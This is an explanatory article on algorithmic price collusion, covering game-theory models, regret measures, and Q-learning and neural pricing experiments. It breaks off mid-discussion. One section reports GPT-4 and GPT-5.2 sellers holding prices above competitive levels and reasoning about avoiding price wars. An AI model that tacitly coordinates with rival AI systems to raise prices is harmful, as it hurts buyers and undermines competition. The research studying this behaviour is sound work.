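# Whether Algorithmic Collusion Requires Threats

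## Competitive prices, repeated pricing and learning algorithms

Algorithmic collusion usually refers to a market in which sellers' pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level, although the sellers never agreed on anything. Economists, computer scientists and competition lawyers disagree about which markets should be called collusive. The hardest case to classify is one in which two sellers' algorithms keep prices high, although neither algorithm threatens the other with a price war and neither seller could earn more by switching software.

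*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the concept of algorithmic collusion to around 2015 and the start of heated debate to a 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market and arrived at high ones by trial and error. Competition law developed around meetings and promises, but "the algorithms definitely are not having drinks with each other," as Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*.

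Definitions of collusion vary, and *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) finds that many share little beyond sustained high prices. The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion by a scheme of rewards and punishments. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, proved that high prices can persist between two profit-maximising algorithms that encode no threat. The computer scientist Jason Hartline denies that this case is collusion, and his *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proposes that regulators test each seller's regret instead. All three positions use the same few ideas from game theory.

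### One round of price setting

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued that firms compete by undercutting one another's prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use a simple version of his model. Two sellers offer the same good, which costs them nothing to make, and total demand is one unit at any price. The sellers simultaneously pick prices from the grid 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, where k is a whole number of at least 20. The examples below use k = 100, so prices run from 0.01 to 1.00 in steps of one cent. The seller with the lower price makes the sale and earns that price, and the other earns nothing. If the prices are equal, each seller serves half the demand and earns half the price. A seller may also randomise its price, in which case its payoff is its expected profit.

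One round of this is called the stage game. A lone seller would never lose a sale by charging a high price, so it would charge 1, which is the monopoly price. Since production is free and the buyer always buys one unit, the average price the buyer pays equals the sum of the two sellers' average profits. Showing that profits are high therefore also shows that prices are high, and most proofs in this area use this approach.

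The standard prediction for what two sellers will charge is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither seller can gain by changing only its own. Suppose both charge some price p, so each earns p/2. A seller that goes one step lower takes the whole market and earns p − 1/k, which is more than p/2 whenever p is above 2/k. With both at 0.80, for instance, each earns 0.40, and a seller that cuts its price to 0.79 earns 0.79. Undercutting is profitable in the same way at every shared price above 0.02. At 0.02, a seller earns 0.01 whether it shares the market or undercuts to 0.01, so it gains nothing by undercutting, and both sellers charging 0.02 is an equilibrium. Both charging 0.01 is also an equilibrium, since a seller that raises its price from there sells nothing.

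Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that even when sellers randomise, no Nash equilibrium of the stage game puts any probability on a price above 2/k. Suppose the highest price the rival ever charges is 3/k or more. A seller that charges the same price makes sales only when the two tie, and then gets only half of them. By charging one step less, it would get all the sales in those cases, at a price only 1/k lower. The rival's top price is therefore never a best response, so neither seller will charge 1. The highest remaining price is then 1 − 1/k, and the same reasoning rules it out. Repeating this rules out every price above 2/k.

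A competitive price is any price that can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, which is a single round of pricing. Here that means 2/k or less. As Quanta Magazine explains, threats have no force in a game that ends after one move, because nobody can follow through. Competitive prices are therefore those that sellers can reach without threats.

"Supra-competitive" ordinarily describes any price above the competitive level, so 0.03 would qualify. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use the term more strictly, for a price that stays above some fixed fraction of the monopoly price however fine the grid becomes. A price of 10/k is five times the competitive maximum but does not meet their definition, because it shrinks towards zero as k grows.

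In Bertrand's model, a price difference of one cent moves the entire market. In real markets, some customers stay with the more expensive seller out of habit or taste. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore repeat their analysis with a logit rule, under which the cheaper seller gets the larger share and a parameter τ sets how sharply customers react to price differences. At τ = 0, the sellers split the market whatever they charge. As τ grows, the rule approaches Bertrand's. The competitive price is about 2/τ when the price grid is fine, so even fully competitive sellers can charge well above cost if customers react weakly. With τ = 10, the competitive price would be roughly 0.2, a fifth of the monopoly price.

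### The same game, many times over

Sellers might have a reason to avoid undercutting each other if they meet every day, but not if they meet only once. In the repeated game, the two sellers play the stage game for many rounds, see what the other did, and add up their profits.

Game theorists have known since the 1950s that repeating a game can greatly enlarge its set of equilibria. This result is called the folk theorem because nobody published it at first. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the classical version. For each player, there is a worst payoff to which the others could hold it. Any feasible outcome that gives every player more than that can be a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, as long as the players care enough about the future. In the pricing game, that worst payoff is tiny,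 since a seller whose rival always charges 0.01 can match that price and earn half a cent a round. Almost every price level between competition and monopoly is therefore possible in equilibrium.

The proof relies on punishment. In the pricing game, both sellers can charge 1 and earn 0.50 a round, on the understanding that if either ever charges less, both will charge 0.01 from then on. A seller that cheats by charging 0.99 earns 0.99 once and 0.005 in every later round. If δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round, continuing to charge 1 is more profitable than cheating when δ is above about one half. For sellers who reprice daily, δ is very nearly 1.

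The punishment is credible in this game, even though it hurts the punisher as well. Once the rival charges 0.01, a seller can do no better than charge 0.01 too, so carrying out the punishment is in its own interest. Fudenberg and Maskin credit this version, in which players fall back on a one-shot Nash equilibrium after any deviation, to the economist James Friedman. In other games, carrying out the harshest punishments lowers the punisher's own payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that these punishments are credible too if players are patient enough, though with more than two players a mild condition must also hold.

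The algorithms in the 2024 work run for a fixed number of rounds, T, and a known last round can undermine collusion. Fudenberg and Maskin give the classic example of the prisoner's dilemma, where players defect in every round because they have nothing to lose by defecting in the last one, and therefore nothing to lose in the one before. They also note that this unravelling can fail when the stage game has more than one equilibrium, and the Bertrand game on a grid has at least two. Suppose the sellers charge 1 until near the end, then charge 0.02 in the closing rounds if nobody has cheated, or 0.01 if somebody has. A seller who cheats gains 0.49 at once and loses 0.005 in each closing round, so 98 closing rounds, a tiny fraction of a million-round game, are enough to cancel the gain.

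The folk theorem shows which outcomes are possible in equilibrium but gives no way of choosing among them. Charging 0.02 in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. But the strategies in the theorem's proofs all include a punishment for departing from the path. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, most of the results in the literature on high algorithmic prices rely on equilibria of this kind, and that is a large part of why economists associate high prices with threats.

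### Algorithms as strategies

In the repeated game, each seller chooses a rule for setting prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues model this by having each seller pick a complete algorithm before the first round. The algorithm has one function for each round, which takes everything the rival has done so far and returns a probability distribution over the seller's next price. They call the set of all such algorithms algorithm space. It contains every pricing program anyone could write for the game, from "always charge 0.50" to the punishment scheme above. The two chosen algorithms then set the prices in every round, and those prices determine the sellers' profits.

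A Nash equilibrium in algorithm space is a pair of algorithms such that neither seller could earn more by deploying any other algorithm against its rival's. The alternatives include algorithms that undercut the rival only in round 37, undercut it a little more each week, or copy its prices with a lag. A seller in such an equilibrium is therefore not missing an obvious profit. However, each seller in the model sees its rival's whole price distribution after every round, whereas a real seller would see only the price the rival charged.

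Treating code as the strategy also reveals a commitment that a list of prices hides. A firm that deploys an algorithm commits to it, at least for a while, and a rival can study how the algorithm behaves and plan around it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues regard this commitment as the central issue.

An algorithm is non-responsive if its prices do not depend on anything the rival has done. A shop that raises its price every December and lowers it every January, whatever its rival does, is non-responsive, while a rule that matches the rival's last price is responsive. A non-responsive algorithm is static if it also uses the same price distribution in every round. For example, a seller that draws its price from the same distribution each morning is static, even if its price changes daily.

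A non-responsive algorithm cannot punish a rival for undercutting it, because it cannot tell whether the rival has done so. If neither algorithm responds to the other, a price cut today has no consequences tomorrow, so each seller's best plan is to play the best reply in each round taken alone, and equilibrium prices are competitive. Permitting only non-responsive algorithms would therefore prevent high prices in equilibrium, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues reject that rule as far too limiting, since it would forbid software to react to market conditions. Any pair of algorithms that holds prices high in equilibrium must include at least one that reacts to its rival, and much of the later argument is about what kind of reaction counts as a threat.

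### Regret and swap regret

A responsive algorithm need not contain anything like a threat. Many pricing programs react to the rival only in order to learn which prices pay, and computer scientists judge such programs by their regret. Regret is an amount of money: how much more the seller would have earned with the best single fixed price in hindsight. Write x_t for the seller's price in round t, y_t for the rival's, and u(x, y) for the seller's profit from charging x against y. Then

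regret = max over prices p of Σ u(p, y_t) − Σ u(x_t, y_t),

where both sums run over all T rounds.

Swap regret sets a harder standard. It is how much more the seller would have earned by replacing, in hindsight, every use of each price with another price of its choice. Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, illustrate the idea with an investor who hears, "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead." Swap regret allows a whole list of such corrections at once, one for each price the seller used. If π is a rule that assigns a replacement to every price, then

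swap regret = max over rules π of Σ u(π(x_t), y_t) − Σ u(x_t, y_t).

A ten-round example shows the difference. The rival charges 0.9 in the first six rounds and 0.5 in the last four. The seller can charge 0.4 or 0.8. It charges 0.4 in the first six rounds and 0.8 in the last four, the reverse of what it should have done.

| Seller's prices | Profit in rounds 1–6 (rival at 0.9) | Profit in rounds 7–10 (rival at 0.5) | Total |
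|---|---|---|---|
| Actual: 0.4, then 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Always 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Always 0.8 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Each 0.4 becomes 0.8, each 0.8 becomes 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

The best fixed price is 0.8, which would have earned 4.8, so the seller's regret is 4.8 − 2.4 = 2.4. The best swap would have earned 6.4, so its swap regret is 4.0. Swap regret is always at least as large as regret, because replacing every price with one fixed price is itself a swap. In Hartline's interpretation of the gap between the two, the seller's price change after round six revealed that it had some information distinguishing the early rounds from the late ones. Swap regret counts the profit it lost by using that information badly.

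A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever prices the rival charges. Its regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, though its total regret can keep rising. Such algorithms are easy to write. The best known, exponential weights, gives every price a weight, raises the weights of prices that would have done well so far, and picks each price with probability proportional to its weight. The randomness is essential because an adversary who could predict the next price could make the algorithm earn nothing in every round. For k prices and T rounds, with profits between 0 and 1, Hartline gives a bound of 2√(ln k / T) on the regret per round. With a hundred prices, that is about 0.043 after ten thousand rounds and about 0.004 after a million.

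A no-swap-regret algorithm meets the same requirement for swap regret. Blum and Mansour found a simple way to build one from ordinary no-regret algorithms. The seller runs a separate copy for each price on the grid. The copy for 0.80 gives most weight to the rounds in which the seller was likely to charge 0.80, and keeps regret low over those rounds, so no other price would have done much better in them. A mixing rule then combines the copies' recommendations into one distribution. The stronger guarantee takes longer to reach. Under the improved bound that Hartline reports, a seller with a hundred prices needs a hundred times as many rounds to get swap regret as low as ordinary regret.

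Both measures calculate what other prices would have earned if the rival's prices had stayed the same. This is misleading if the rival would have retaliated, though harmless if it would have charged the same prices anyway. Under the punishment scheme described earlier, when both sellers charge 1 in every round, neither can gain by deploying a different algorithm, because any cut would set off the price war. But against a rival that always charged 1, a price of 0.99 would have earned nearly twice as much, so each seller has a regret of 0.49 a round. A seller's algorithm can therefore be a best response to the rival's algorithm even when the seller's regret is large. This is why regret is attractive to a regulator looking for collusion, and why low regret is different from profit maximisation.

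### When every seller has low swap regret

Swap regret is appealing because of a classical theorem about what happens when every seller keeps it low. The theorem uses the concept of a correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over pairs of prices. If a referee drew a pair from this distribution and privately told each seller its own price, neither seller could gain by charging a different price while the other obeyed. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two prices are drawn independently.

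In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), Hart and Mas-Colell built on work by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra to prove that the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria of the stage game exactly when every player's swap regret vanishes. Blum and Mansour showed that if no seller's swap regret exceeds R after T rounds, the record is a correlated equilibrium up to an error of R/T. To see why, suppose a referee picks one of the past rounds at random and tells each seller the price it charged in that round. The most a seller could gain by disobeying is its swap regret per round, so when that is close to zero, obeying is close to optimal.

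Over the whole record, the frequencies of the different price pairs settle down, though Hartline stresses that the prices themselves may cycle forever. This hardly matters in the Bertrand game, because Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices in every correlated equilibrium are at or below 2/k. As with high Nash prices, the reason is that a seller told to charge the highest price in use would do better one step lower. So two sellers who both have vanishing swap regret end up at competitive prices, a result that others had already established for more general markets.

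Having no ordinary regret does not guarantee competitive prices. Suppose the two sellers always happen to charge the same price, which varies between 0.36 and 1. For any q in that range, the price is at least q in a fraction 0.36/q of the rounds, so it is 0.72 or more in half of them and exactly 1 in 36% of them. The average price is then about 0.72, and each seller earns a little over 0.36 a round. A fixed price of q would have won a sale in at most 0.36/q of the rounds and so earned at most 0.36 a round, which means neither seller has any regret. But a seller that charged a cent less in every round would have nearly doubled its profit, so its swap regret is about 0.35 a round.

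Game theorists call such a pattern a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) relies on the fact that for any pattern of this type, however high the prices, some pair of no-regret algorithms can produce it. The common algorithms don't seem to reach the high-priced patterns. In the same paper's simulations, exponential weights and a closely related algorithm ran for a million rounds on a grid of 15 prices and converged to the competitive level.

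The theorem about swap regret requires every seller to have no swap regret. If only one seller uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, the algorithm guarantees that the seller priced well against whatever the rival charged, but not that its prices will be low. If the rival is static and often charges 0.90, the learning seller will learn to charge a high price too, because that is more profitable.

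## Collusion defined as reward and punishment

A seller that keeps charging 0.90 while its rival undercuts it gives up profit in every round. Most economists define collusion by the rewards and punishments that would lead a profit-seeking seller to charge that much. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) gives a version of this definition for pricing software.

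He treats collusion as a kind of conduct that exists regardless of the law. Representatives of Pope Paul II and King Ferdinand of Naples agreed to restrict competition in the sale of alum more than four centuries before the United States passed its first cartel law in 1890.

### Why a high price depends on the rival

Firms that charge competitive prices would all earn more if they all raised their prices. But a firm that raised its price alone would lose customers to rivals that still charged the competitive price. A high price is worth charging only if rivals charge one too, so each firm needs some way to get the others to raise theirs.

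According to Harrington, firms solve this problem by making their future prices depend on what their rivals do now. In his example, which is the same scheme that supports high prices in the folk theorem, a single price cut leads all firms to charge the competitive price permanently. Other punishments are possible, such as a short period of prices below cost before high prices return. Firms can also use the same method to protect exclusive sales territories or a division of customers. Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that contain such a reward-punishment scheme, which rewards a firm for keeping to the supra-competitive outcome and punishes it for departing from it.

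On this definition, high prices are a result of collusion but can also have other causes. Harrington gives the example of firms that persuade a government to set a minimum price above the competitive level. He does not count this as collusion, because the regulation keeps prices up. The example doesn't settle whether collusion requires a punishment scheme, because a price floor makes undercutting illegal. The harder case is one where sellers are free to undercut each other and nobody threatens them, but they keep prices high anyway.

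Harrington compares a collusive scheme to a contract that no court will enforce. It has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each firm always does better by complying, so the punishment must cost a firm more than it gains by undercutting. The punishment must also be credible, so carrying it out must be in the punishers' own interest. Finally, the firms need a mutual understanding that they are all using the scheme, since it is worth adopting only if the others have adopted it. (Courts also care how the firms reached that understanding, which is a separate legal question.)

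### When the punishment is large enough

In the Bertrand game on a grid, permanent punishment kept both sellers at the monopoly price when the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round, was above about one half. Without a grid, the threshold is easy to derive. Two sellers split a monopoly profit of 1 in each round, and a seller that undercuts takes almost all of it once and earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is worth

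0.5 + 0.5δ + 0.5δ² + … = 0.5/(1 − δ),

and undercutting is worth 1. Collusion therefore holds if 0.5/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means δ must be at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, the high price is worth 5 and undercutting is worth 1. At δ = 0.4, the high price is worth only about 0.83, so the seller undercuts.

With more sellers, each has a smaller share to protect and just as much to gain by undercutting. If n sellers split the profit equally, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1 − 1/n, which is two thirds for three sellers and three quarters for four.

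The punishment doesn't have to last forever. Suppose the two sellers return to the high price after L rounds of earning nothing. A seller that undercuts then gains 0.5 at once and loses 0.5(δ + δ² + … + δ^L) later. One round of punishment is not enough to deter this, because δ is less than 1. Two rounds are enough once δ is above about 0.62. At δ = 0.95, two rounds cost the undercutter about 0.93, nearly double what it gained. Patient sellers can therefore sustain a monopoly price with only the prospect of a short price war.

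### The founding experiment

Harrington assumed, for the sake of his legal argument, that learning programs could arrive at such schemes on their own. Others doubted this because a repeated game has so many equilibria and the programs have no obvious way to settle on one. Klein (2020), in *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion*, quotes a joke by the economists Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis about two neural networks confused by a continuum of equilibria.

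Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, examined the question by testing a simple kind of learning program called Q-learning. The program keeps a table of estimates of how much long-run profit each price would bring in each situation it might face. After each round, it updates the estimate for the price it charged, using the profit it earned and the value of the situation it reached. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random.

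In the main version of the experiment, two such programs sold slightly different products that cost 1 to make. Some customers stayed with the more expensive seller, so the competitive price was about 1.47, well above cost. The monopoly price was about 1.92. Each program chose among 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. Its table therefore had 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 possible situations. The discount factor was 0.95. The programs started with no knowledge of the market, could not communicate, and had no instruction to collude.

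Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each. They treated a session as finished when neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured the profit gain, which is 0% if the sellers earn competitive profits and 100% if they earn monopoly profits. It was between 70% and 90%. Prices were nearly always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's.

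This result alone does not satisfy Harrington's definition, since the programs might not have discovered that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues argue that a reward-punishment scheme distinguishes collusion from such a failure, because it allows high prices to be an equilibrium that does "not result from a failure to optimize." In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Assad, Calvano and colleagues (2021) argue that the distinction also matters in practice. They explain that if the programs had merely failed to learn, a better program or a human manager would soon notice that a small price cut wins most of the customers, and competition would bring prices down.

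One way to check is to make punishment impossible or pointless, and high profits largely disappeared when this was done. Programs with no memory cannot punish, and their profit gain was only slightly larger than the coarse price grid alone would produce. Punishment also should not deter programs that give little weight to future profits. In this market, permanent punishment can sustain the monopoly price only if δ is above about 0.4. At δ = 0.35, the profit gain was 16%, of which the price grid could account for about 12 percentage points.

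### Forcing a price cut

The most direct evidence comes from the now-standard test for a reward-punishment scheme. Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for a single round, to the price that would earn it the most in that round. They then let both programs return to their learned rules and observed how they responded.

The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed gradually, usually returning to their old level after five to seven rounds. For example, when both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the undercutting seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4%.

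When the forced price cut was small, both programs set even lower prices in the next round before recovering. Calvano and colleagues point out that this is easy to explain as a price war but hard to explain as prices drifting back to a resting point after a disturbance, which would not count as punishment. Harsher punishment also went with higher profit across the learning settings (a correlation of 0.76).

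None of the programs learned to punish a price cut forever. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the random experiments the programs make while learning. With permanent punishment, one of these experiments would eventually have set off an endless price war. Programs that return to their earlier prices after punishing a cut can recover from such accidents.

The profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. The thresholds above suggest that collusion gets harder as sellers are added, but the discount factor of 0.95 is far above all of them, so impatience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Learning also became harder, because the table grew to about 50,000 entries with three sellers and more than 750,000 with four. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to explore, the gain rose to nearly 75%.

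### How closely the programs fit the definition

The schemes were nearly self-enforcing. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, both programs played exact best responses to each other in about half of sessions. Averaged over all sessions, a program gave up only about 0.2% of its profit by not playing the best response.

The credibility of the punishments is more doubtful. In a fully credible scheme, each program would respond optimally in all 225 situations, including those that arise only after a deviation, but such schemes were very rare. The punishments made undercutting unprofitable, but they were not always in the punisher's own interest. This may matter less for software than for managers, because a firm that deploys a program is committed to its punishments until it changes the program.

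What mutual understanding means here is also unclear. Both programs ended up charging the same constant price in only a little over a quarter of the sessions. In the others, their prices differed, cycled, or both. Assad and colleagues report that when programs trained in separate markets were put together, price wars broke out at first, but the programs quickly learned to return to high prices. Each program had apparently learned to deal with one particular rival and had to learn again when paired with another.

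In a 2021 study, Timo Klein, an economist at the consultancy Oxera and Utrecht University, also found that Q-learning programs can learn collusive strategies. The sellers in his study take turns setting prices. Calvano and colleagues are wary of such models because each seller has to keep its price fixed during the other's turn. Real software can reprice very quickly, and the forced delay may itself make coordination easier.

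A program that estimates only its profit in the current round, and ignores how rivals will respond, cannot learn to threaten retaliation. Klein infers from economic theory that such a program cannot produce collusion by itself unless somebody has specified it wrongly. The learner in the theorem by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues is roughly this kind of program, yet prices stay high. Klein's inference therefore holds only if collusion requires a threat.

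### Faster learning

With settings in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 97 years if a seller changes its price every hour.

Real sellers seem to have reached high prices much sooner. Assad and colleagues describe a study of German petrol stations in which researchers inferred that a station had started using pricing software when its pricing habits changed suddenly. In areas with two stations, margins rose by about 28% if both had adopted the software and did not change if only one had. The increase began about a year after adoption. Assad and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the software learned to collude, since software that could not compete would have raised margins at once. This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers could not make a station cut its price to see how its rival's software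 responded.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, asked whether a more modern learning method would be faster. He used the same simulated market but let sellers charge any price in a continuous range. His programs use one neural network to estimate long-run profit and another to choose the price. Q-learning updates a single table entry per round, while these networks also update their estimates for similar prices, so they learn more from each observation.

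Frick's programs could reach collusive outcomes within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly pricing, but this result was much less reliable than with Q-learning. He ran 100 simulations and repeated the forced-deviation test with each seller. In 36% of these tests, the price cut was unprofitable: the rival punished it for one round, and then both sellers gradually raised their prices again. In the rest, the gain from the cut was typically on the order of hundredths of a percent.

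That gain is small in large part because Frick forces a cut in one round and averages the change in profit over 100 rounds. As he notes, an unpunished cut that raised profit by 20% for one round would show up as a gain of only 0.2%. A seller whose rival never responds could make the same cut in every round and keep the full benefit each time. A tiny measured gain therefore does not show that the seller has almost nothing to gain from undercutting.

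The 36% also needs careful interpretation, because the figure was 41% after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive. A forced cut can hardly be profitable when prices are already competitive, whether or not the rival punishes it. The test is therefore informative only when prices are also high. The average profit gain in Frick's simulations was about 30%, below his 40% benchmark for sellers that pick prices uniformly at random.

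Frick also tried a different learning method, proximal policy optimisation. Sellers using it reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices regardless of what the rival did. By Harrington's definition, these sellers were not colluding, even though they earned much higher profits than the sellers that had learned to punish.

### Language models that worry about price wars

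*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) replaced the learning programs with GPT-4. Each seller's model received instructions to maximise long-run profit, data from the last 100 rounds, and its own notes from the previous round. The instructions did not mention retaliation. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds, without the long training that Q-learning requires.

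The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that profit was the main goal, and the other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but sellers with the profit-focused version earned close to monopoly profits.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues looked for mentions of price wars in the models' notes. They found only 239 in more than 88,000 sentences, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. They then returned to earlier points in the simulations, replaced a model's notes with a warning about price wars, and let it choose a price again. It charged 0.039 more on average, less than a tenth of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. Notes that recommended undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. The prospect of retaliation therefore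 does seem to raise the models' prices, though the effect in this experiment was modest.

The evidence that the models retaliate is weaker. With the profit-focused instructions, a seller charged about 0.01 less after a round in which its rival's price was 0.10 lower. With the other instructions, the response was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, but ordinary competition could produce the same pattern, because in this market a seller's most profitable price falls when its rival's price falls. Fish and colleagues did not force a price cut to test whether it would be profitable.

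At Harrington's suggestion, they also told the models that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. Economic theory predicts that less patient sellers find it harder to collude. But the average price barely changed, falling from 1.689 to 1.685, and the models' notes mentioned price wars more often. This does not refute the theory, since the instructions gave no discount rate and a slightly impatient seller would still be far more patient than collusion requires.

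The August 2026 version of the study adds simulations with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. With the profit-focused instructions, the average price was 1.79, again well above the competitive 1.47. The study measured prices and profits in these simulations but not retaliation. Fish and colleagues call the outcome algorithmic collusion under a broader definition that Harrington and three co-authors proposed in 2024. That definition covers any supra-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. The GPT-5.2 results don't establish whether the models colluded under Harrington's earlier definition, because nobody has tested how they respond to a price cut.

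## High prices that come from failing to optimise

Two sellers may both charge 0.80 because each would face a price war if it charged less, or because neither has discovered that charging 0.79 would nearly double its profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices genuine collusion when a reward-punishment scheme sustains them, and spurious collusion when the algorithms are missing opportunities to earn more.

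One test for whether collusion is spurious or genuine is whether one seller could earn more by changing its algorithm while the other keeps its own. It could if the collusion is spurious, because a better algorithm would undercut, but not if the collusion is genuine, because the punishment for undercutting would cost the seller more than it gained. Frick's simulations showed that forcing a price cut for a single round is only a partial version of this test.

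The test is easiest to apply when the programs have no memory or give no weight to future profits, because punishment cannot then sustain high prices. Competitive pricing is the only equilibrium in both cases, so if prices are high, at least one program is failing to optimise.

### Too little exploration

Calvano and colleagues created both situations on purpose. Two Q-learning programs sold identical goods, each choosing from the same 15 prices. The goods cost 1 to make, and buyers would pay up to 2. In the first simulations, the programs had no memory of past prices. Some pairs tried random prices, constantly at first and then less and less often. Their prices almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

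Other pairs used a method called optimistic initialisation, in which the program never picks a price at random. Every price starts with a profit estimate far above anything it could earn. The program charges one price, earns less than estimated, lowers that estimate, and moves on to whichever price now has the highest estimate. This continues until the estimates match actual profits. These pairs settled at prices well above cost, probably because a program may have tried a low price while its rival was charging something quite different, and then never tried it again. A market with a learning rival is always changing, and Calvano and colleagues note that a standard textbook warns against using the method in changing environments.

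They then gave the programs a one-round memory and varied the discount factor δ. With random exploration, prices were competitive when δ was low and rose as δ increased, eventually yielding more than 80% of monopoly profits. With optimistic initialisation, prices were high even when δ was close to zero, which is too low for the threat of a future price war to deter price cuts. When they forced price cuts to test this difference, the programs that had explored at random punished the cuts, while the optimistic programs with no memory or a δ near zero did not.

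A table with two prices shows how a program can get stuck. Suppose each seller in the Bertrand game chooses only between 1 and 0.99, and its program's estimates for both prices start at 0. If both sellers happen to charge 1 in the early rounds, each earns 0.50 a round, and the estimate for charging 1 climbs towards 0.5. The program updates only the estimate for the price it charged, so the estimate for undercutting stays at 0.

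| Price | Program's estimate | Actual profit while the rival charges 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high) | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 (undercut) | 0 | 0.99 |

Once the program stops experimenting, it always charges the price with the highest estimate. It therefore charges 1 forever and never corrects the error in the second row.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that this can happen with any number of sellers and any finite price grid. Their programs remember the last round's prices and experiment until a fixed deadline. Until then, each program draws its price at random, favouring prices with higher estimates. In the version of November 2026, they start from a table of zeros and calculate the chance of one particular run of luck, in which every seller draws the same high price in every round before the deadline. The probability of locking in that price is at least the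 product, over all those rounds and all sellers, of

1 / (1 + m·e^(−y/β)),

where m is the number of other prices on the grid, β measures how random the experiments are, and y is a lower bound on how far the estimate for the high price has risen by that round. In the first two rounds y is zero, so each seller is equally likely to draw any price. After that, the odds increasingly favour the high price.

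In the two-price example, with two sellers, δ = 0.95, a learning rate of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the formula gives a lower bound of about 5%, almost regardless of how long the experiments last. With 15 prices, the bound cannot exceed one in 50,625. Both bounds count only one path to the high price, so they show that lock-in is possible but not how often it happens. Chica and colleagues also show that the same mechanism can lock in a competitive price, as long as sellers make some profit at it. Luck in the early rounds can therefore lead two identical markets to different prices.

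Even a seller with no competitors can make this kind of mistake. Chica and colleagues trace the idea to a 1974 paper by the economist Michael Rothschild. In that paper, a seller that experiments optimally may still settle on the wrong price, because it learns about a price only by charging it. When a seller with competitors makes the mistake, it has failed to learn the value of undercutting them.

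The economists Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin applied this explanation to algorithmic collusion more broadly. According to Chica and colleagues, Abada and Lambin attribute the seemingly collusive prices of Q-learning programs to imperfect exploration rather than sophistication. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues write that the programs in this line of work retained too little information to encode threats, and reached high prices only when their ability to explore was limited. The programs in an early simulation study, published by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in 2008, also seem to have explored too little. According to Calvano and colleagues, they cut back on experimenting so quickly that they could not learn properly.

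### Experiments that coincide

A seller learns the value of undercutting only if it charges a low price while its rival charges a high one, so even frequent experimentation does not help if the sellers always experiment together.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, studied sellers that run price experiments as if they had no competitors. Each seller's program uses the upper confidence bound (UCB) method. For each price, the program adds the average profit so far to a bonus that is larger for prices it has rarely charged, then charges the price with the highest total. A monopolist using this method would be certain to find its best price eventually.

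In their simulated market, a seller that charges p when its rival charges r sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r units. Units cost nothing to make. The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. If sellers could charge only these two prices, a seller's profits would be as follows.

| Seller's price | Rival charges 0.40 | Rival charges 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.240 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.192 |

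Charging the low price, 0.40, is more profitable whatever the rival does. But Hansen and colleagues prove that with two such prices and no random variation in demand, both UCB programs end up charging the high price almost all the time. Each program tries both prices once in the first two rounds. Whether the sellers' prices match in both rounds or differ in both, the two programs finish with identical records. The method is deterministic after that, so they make identical choices from the third round on. From then on, each program records a profit of 0.144 when both prices are low and 0.192 when both are high, which makes the high price look more profitable.

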